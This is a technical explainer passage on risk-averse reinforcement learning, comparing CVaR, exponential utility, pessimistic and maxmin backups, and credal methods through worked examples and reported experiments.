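With λ = 5 per cent, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consists of the 1 per cent that end in disaster and 4 per cent that don't. Their average is −20, so the risky action is worth 1 − 18 = −17. At λ = 100 per cent, CVaR is the plain average, and as λ goes to 0 it approaches the worst case. λ has no unit, like β but unlike η and θ.

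CVaR and the robust formula are closely related. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, stress that a large class of risk measures, including CVaR, can be written as a worst case over a set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5 per cent, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 20, so in the worst case the 1 per cent chance of disaster becomes 20 per cent.

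In the example maze, all of these backups reduce to the max backup and send the agent over the Ledge. Every move there has one certain result, and the minimum, the CVaR or the log-average-exponential of a single number is that number. Of the two examples, caution about chance therefore works only in the gamble, and caution about choices works only in the maze.

Whether a danger counts as a matter of choice or of chance can depend on how the designer models it. A robot's clumsy steps, for example, may count as its own bad choices or as slips of the environment. If the transition probabilities include the slips, an agent that uses CVaR with λ = 10 per cent leaves the Ledge once slips happen more than 0.5 per cent of the time, while the max agent leaves only once they happen more than 5 per cent of the time. If the model omits the slips, only an operator over actions can provide a safety margin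 for them.

### One step at a time, or the whole return

Ordinary Q-learning can learn from single transitions because its targets average to the quantity it estimates. This does not hold for the logarithm of an average or for a worst share, so a single next state is not enough to estimate either. Thoppe and colleagues keep a second table that tracks the average inside the logarithm and learns faster than the Q-values. The Q-values then move towards the logarithm of the tracked average.

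Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, manage with one table per value of θ, by changing the size of the step. If z is the target minus the old estimate, their update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ 1 − exp(−θ z) ]

With θ = 0.1, a target 10 above the current estimate raises the estimate by 0.63 α, and a target 10 below lowers it by 1.72 α. The estimate settles where these increases and decreases balance on average, which is the exponential-utility value.

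Applying a risk measure at every step can give a rare disaster more weight than applying it once to the total return. For example, a disaster that needs two accidents in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance, happens once in ten thousand attempts. CVaR of the total return with λ = 5 per cent gives this disaster a weight of 0.2 per cent. Applied step by step, CVaR raises each 1 per cent chance to 20 per cent, which gives the disaster a weight of 4 per cent.

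Exponential utility has a version of this problem too. Thoppe and colleagues equate the solution of their recursion with the expected exponential utility of the discounted total, but the two can differ when γ is below 1, because the recursion raises an average to the power γ, while the direct calculation raises each value to that power before averaging. They agree in the gamble, which has only one random draw, and they always agree without discounting, the case Su and colleagues treat.

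For CVaR of the total return, the agent has to remember how the episode has gone so far. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, add a running budget z to the state, following earlier work. After a reward r, the budget becomes (r + z)/γ. Writing x₋ for the amount by which x falls below zero, the backup is

V(s, z) = max over a of [ z₋ − (r + z)₋ + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, (r + z)/γ) ]

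The reward inside the brackets counts only changes in the shortfall. An agent can ignore small losses when it is well above its threshold but has to be careful near it, so the best action in the same place may depend on how close the agent is to the threshold. The same table works for every λ, and a final search over the starting budget gives the policy for the chosen one.

Muni and colleagues tested this on a grid where a robot crosses rough terrain. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a crater carries a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They divided the budget into 5,000 levels, trained with ten random seeds and ran 10,000 episodes for each value of λ. As λ fell from 1 towards 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters and its worst episodes improved. Around λ = 0.5 to 0.6, it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route.

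Su and colleagues report a stranger result in a cliff world where the chosen move works 91 per cent of the time and each of the other three moves happens 3 per cent of the time. They used a risk measure related to exponential utility, with a confidence level that runs from 0 (the worst case) to 1 (the average). Over 48,000 episodes, the policy for level 0.2 earned 1.92 on average and the less cautious policy for level 0.6 earned −0.07, although more caution should lower the average or leave it unchanged. The measure always lies between the worst outcome and the average. Every return of the cautious policy was above 0, so on these episodes it scores above 0 at level 0.6, while the other policy scores at most −0.07 and cannot have been optimal. The discrepancy may arise because each simulated episode stopped after 20,000 steps, while the theory assumes unlimited time, or because learning was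 unfinished.

### An underwater robot and a hazardous road

Patel and Ruszczyński wanted a method that would work with neural networks, and theirs is very simple. For each action they sample N next states and build the target from the worst of them. With N = 2 and rewards instead of costs, the target is

r + γ · min( V(s′₁), V(s′₂) )

where each V is still the value of the best action. In the two-state gamble, two draws include the disaster 1.99 per cent of the time, so the risky action is worth about −0.79 and the agent refuses it. Larger values of N bring the method closer to the worst case.

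They applied it to a simulated underwater robot that gathers information at collection points and delivers it at transmission points. At each step something may destroy the robot. The network selects only whether to head for the nearest collection point or the nearest transmission point, and a standard shortest-path algorithm steers the robot there. Training took 8,000 episodes on 7-by-7 grids. The test compared N = 2 with N = 1, the ordinary average, in 300 new 10-by-10 environments with 14 collection points. The semideviation in the table is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of the mean, where outcomes better than the mean count as zero.

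| Chance of destruction per step | Mean reward, N = 1 | Mean reward, N = 2 | Semideviation, N = 1 | Semideviation, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229.3 | 220.0 | 742 | 719 |
| 5% | 127.2 | 129.4 | 211 | 186 |
| 10% | 38.0 | 51.7 | 122 | 112 |

Without destruction, caution lowered the mean by 4 per cent and the semideviation by 3 per cent. With destruction, the cautious robot did better on both measures. It avoided long trips with a full load and delivered at the nearest transmission point instead.

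Caution raised the average, which looks odd, but neither robot had experienced destruction as an event during training. Patel and Ruszczyński had instead included it in the discount factor, which is exact only for N = 1. They explain the result by caution's link with robust methods, since the cautious robot had prepared for a range of environments that happened to include the test environment. I would be wary of the exact sizes, though.

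The semideviations are above 100 across 300 environments, so a gain of 2 points in the mean could easily be chance. The gain of 14 points is about as large as the standard error of a single mean. Both robots faced the same environments, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than if they had faced different ones.

Patel and Ruszczyński also tested a hand-made rule with a very cautious setting. Its mean rewards were 62, −67 and −98 in the three conditions, and its semideviation was the highest of the three policies in the first two. The rule gave up a lot of reward without gaining any protection, because its caution did not target the outcomes that caused the harm.

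All these methods need the odds, or at least samples of the outcomes. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the agent has seen too little. In their driving task, an 8-step road crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, while a 26-step detour is safe. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a crash ends the drive with a penalty of 8, and reaching the goal earns 40. About 27 per cent of drives on the short road end in a crash, but it still earns more on average than the detour, 20.4 against 14.

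The agents plan from a fixed set of data that contains 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of every hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues drew 150 such data sets for each number of observations and simulated 1,000 drives per plan. They compared three agents:

- The first maximises the average reward under the estimated crash rates. It crashed on 27 per cent of drives.
- The second minimises the CVaR of the loss, with λ = 10 per cent, under the same estimates. It took the detour once the data showed the danger, but while they contained few or no crashes it drove into the hazard.
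- The third also uses CVaR, but it replaces each estimated crash rate with the range of rates that the data leave plausible, called a credal set. It never crashed.

The CVaR agent fails because CVaR at 10 per cent multiplies probabilities by at most ten, which leaves an estimated crash probability of zero unchanged. If the data cover a hazard cell eight times, there is a 43 per cent chance that they show no crash there. The credal agent would then still allow for a crash rate of up to 21 per cent, or up to 9 per cent after twenty crash-free observations.

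The range alone would not have been enough either, because with plenty of data it shrinks towards the true 10 per cent, and an agent that maximises its average return then prefers the short road. The two reasons for planning against a set of distributions therefore differ in practice, since more data shrinks a set that represents ignorance but not one that represents dislike of risk.

The credal agent depends on knowing the rest of the map well. Even after 1,000 observations without a crash, its upper limit on the crash rate of each ordinary cell is still slightly above zero, and these limits add up to 4.6 per cent over the detour. With much less data about ordinary cells, the detour would look dangerous too. The task is also small and designed to bring out differences between the agents, so the perfect record is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

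### When the estimates are noisy

Uncertainty about estimates matters even when the world holds no danger. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the max is 0.5 on average. By the same argument, the min averages −0.5. Both biases come from selecting among existing errors, since the max favours overestimates and the min favours underestimates. The mean of the two estimates is unbiased.

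Lan, Pan and colleagues, in *Maxmin Q-learning*, give a formula for M equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −τ and τ. The max backup overestimates the target on average by

γ τ (M − 1) / (M + 1)

and by symmetry the min backup underestimates it by the same amount. With four actions, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.54 in either direction. If such noise persists in every state, the biases build up from one backup to the next and can reach ten times that size.

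An agent that uses min over actions can't distinguish this downward bias from danger. A harmless corridor with two moves seems to be worth −0.3 and a harmless open square with five moves −0.6, so the agent avoids the square only because it offers more choices. It also avoids places it knows little about, because its errors are larger there. An agent that uses max tends to correct its mistakes, because it visits the places it overestimates and the visits bring the estimates down. But an agent that uses min stays away from the places it underestimates, so its mistakes persist for the same reason as the anxious agent's fear.

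A test problem from Lan and colleagues shows both errors. From the start, going right ends the episode with 0. Going left leads to a state with eight actions, each of which pays μ on average plus random noise between −1 and 1. With exact values, max, mean and min would all value this state at μ. But if the agent learns with a constant learning rate of 0.1, its estimates never settle, and on average the highest of the eight is about 0.19 too high and the lowest about 0.19 too low. If μ is 0.1, the min agent values going left at about −0.09 and wrongly goes right. If μ is −0.1, the max agent values going left at about +0.09 and wrongly does so.

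Lan and colleagues ran the problem 5,000 times with a lower learning rate of 0.01. They compared Q-learning with Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate values because it picks the best action with one table and reads that action's value from another. With μ = 0.1, Q-learning learned fastest and Double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy. With μ = −0.1, every method found the right policy, and Double Q-learning found it fastest. So a bias can help or hurt, depending on whether the noisy part of the environment is worth visiting.

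The same trick would help a min agent, which could pick the worst action with one table and read that action's value from the other. This would remove the bias entirely in the problem above, but in general it would err towards too little pessimism.

Other methods take a minimum over several estimates of one action. Clipped double Q-learning, part of an algorithm for continuous control called TD3, trains two networks and uses the lower value:

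r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the action that the agent's current policy would take, plus a little random noise. Maxmin Q-learning, the method of Lan and colleagues, keeps N estimates of every action, takes the lowest for each action and then the max over actions. With four actions and the same noise as before, the bias is +0.54 for one estimate, +0.17 for two, −0.06 for three and −0.50 for eight. A designer can therefore choose N so that the bias nearly disappears. (The estimates share the data, so each one also becomes noisier as N grows.)

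Neither method assumes that the agent will behave badly. Once the estimates are accurate, they are all equal, and their minimum is the ordinary Q-value. A Maxmin agent with accurate estimates crosses the Ledge and accepts the gamble, as Q-learning does, so the min in its code does not make it cautious.

The minimum does change behaviour while the estimates are still poor. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues note in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that lowering uncertain values discourages exploration. They trained an optimistic and a pessimistic version of one algorithm on two simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the pessimistic version did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Their own method learns during training whether optimism or pessimism is working better.

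Estimation errors also affect caution about chance. Patel and Ruszczyński point out that noise in the values of the next states makes the worse of two look worse than it is. This biases the target downward, while the max over actions biases it upward. They remove the upward bias with a version of Double Q-learning and accept the downward one, which they consider harmless in a method meant to be cautious.

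### Matching the method to the danger

If the agent's control is unreliable and the designer knows how often it fails, those failures belong in the transition probabilities. If nobody knows how often or how badly it fails, mixing a share of the min or the mean over actions into the backup leaves a margin for error. CVaR and exponential utility are the natural choices for severe bad luck with known odds. If the odds are uncertain, the agent needs a range of them, as in robust and credal methods. If the value estimates are noisy, it needs several estimates of the same action's value.

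The full worst case has a narrower use. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, consider it suitable when engineers can put reliable bounds on the disturbances, the bounds don't change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to be useful. They say it has been very successful in aerospace.

Nothing prevents a designer from combining these methods, because they act on different parts of the target:

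r + γ · Risk over s′ of [ Op over a′ of minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

CVaR, exponential utility and the worst case are all non-expansions over next states, just as min, mean and max are over actions. Composing non-expansions gives another non-expansion, so exact backups still converge to a single solution when γ is below 1. The credal driver already combines caution about chance with caution about estimates.

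However, combining a pessimistic backup with CVaR can give far more pessimistic values than either gives alone. In the two-state gamble, the starting state is worth 0 under the min backup alone or under CVaR alone (λ = 5 per cent, with a max over actions). With min and CVaR together, the agent assumes that it will gamble at every later step and that each gamble carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, so the starting state is worth about −61. Such an agent would accept a certain loss of 50 to leave a state where it could stay safely for ever without loss. Replacing the min with the β-pessimistic backup at β = 0.1 still gives about −14. A designer who combines the two should therefore make each one milder than it would be alone, and check the values of states known to be safe.
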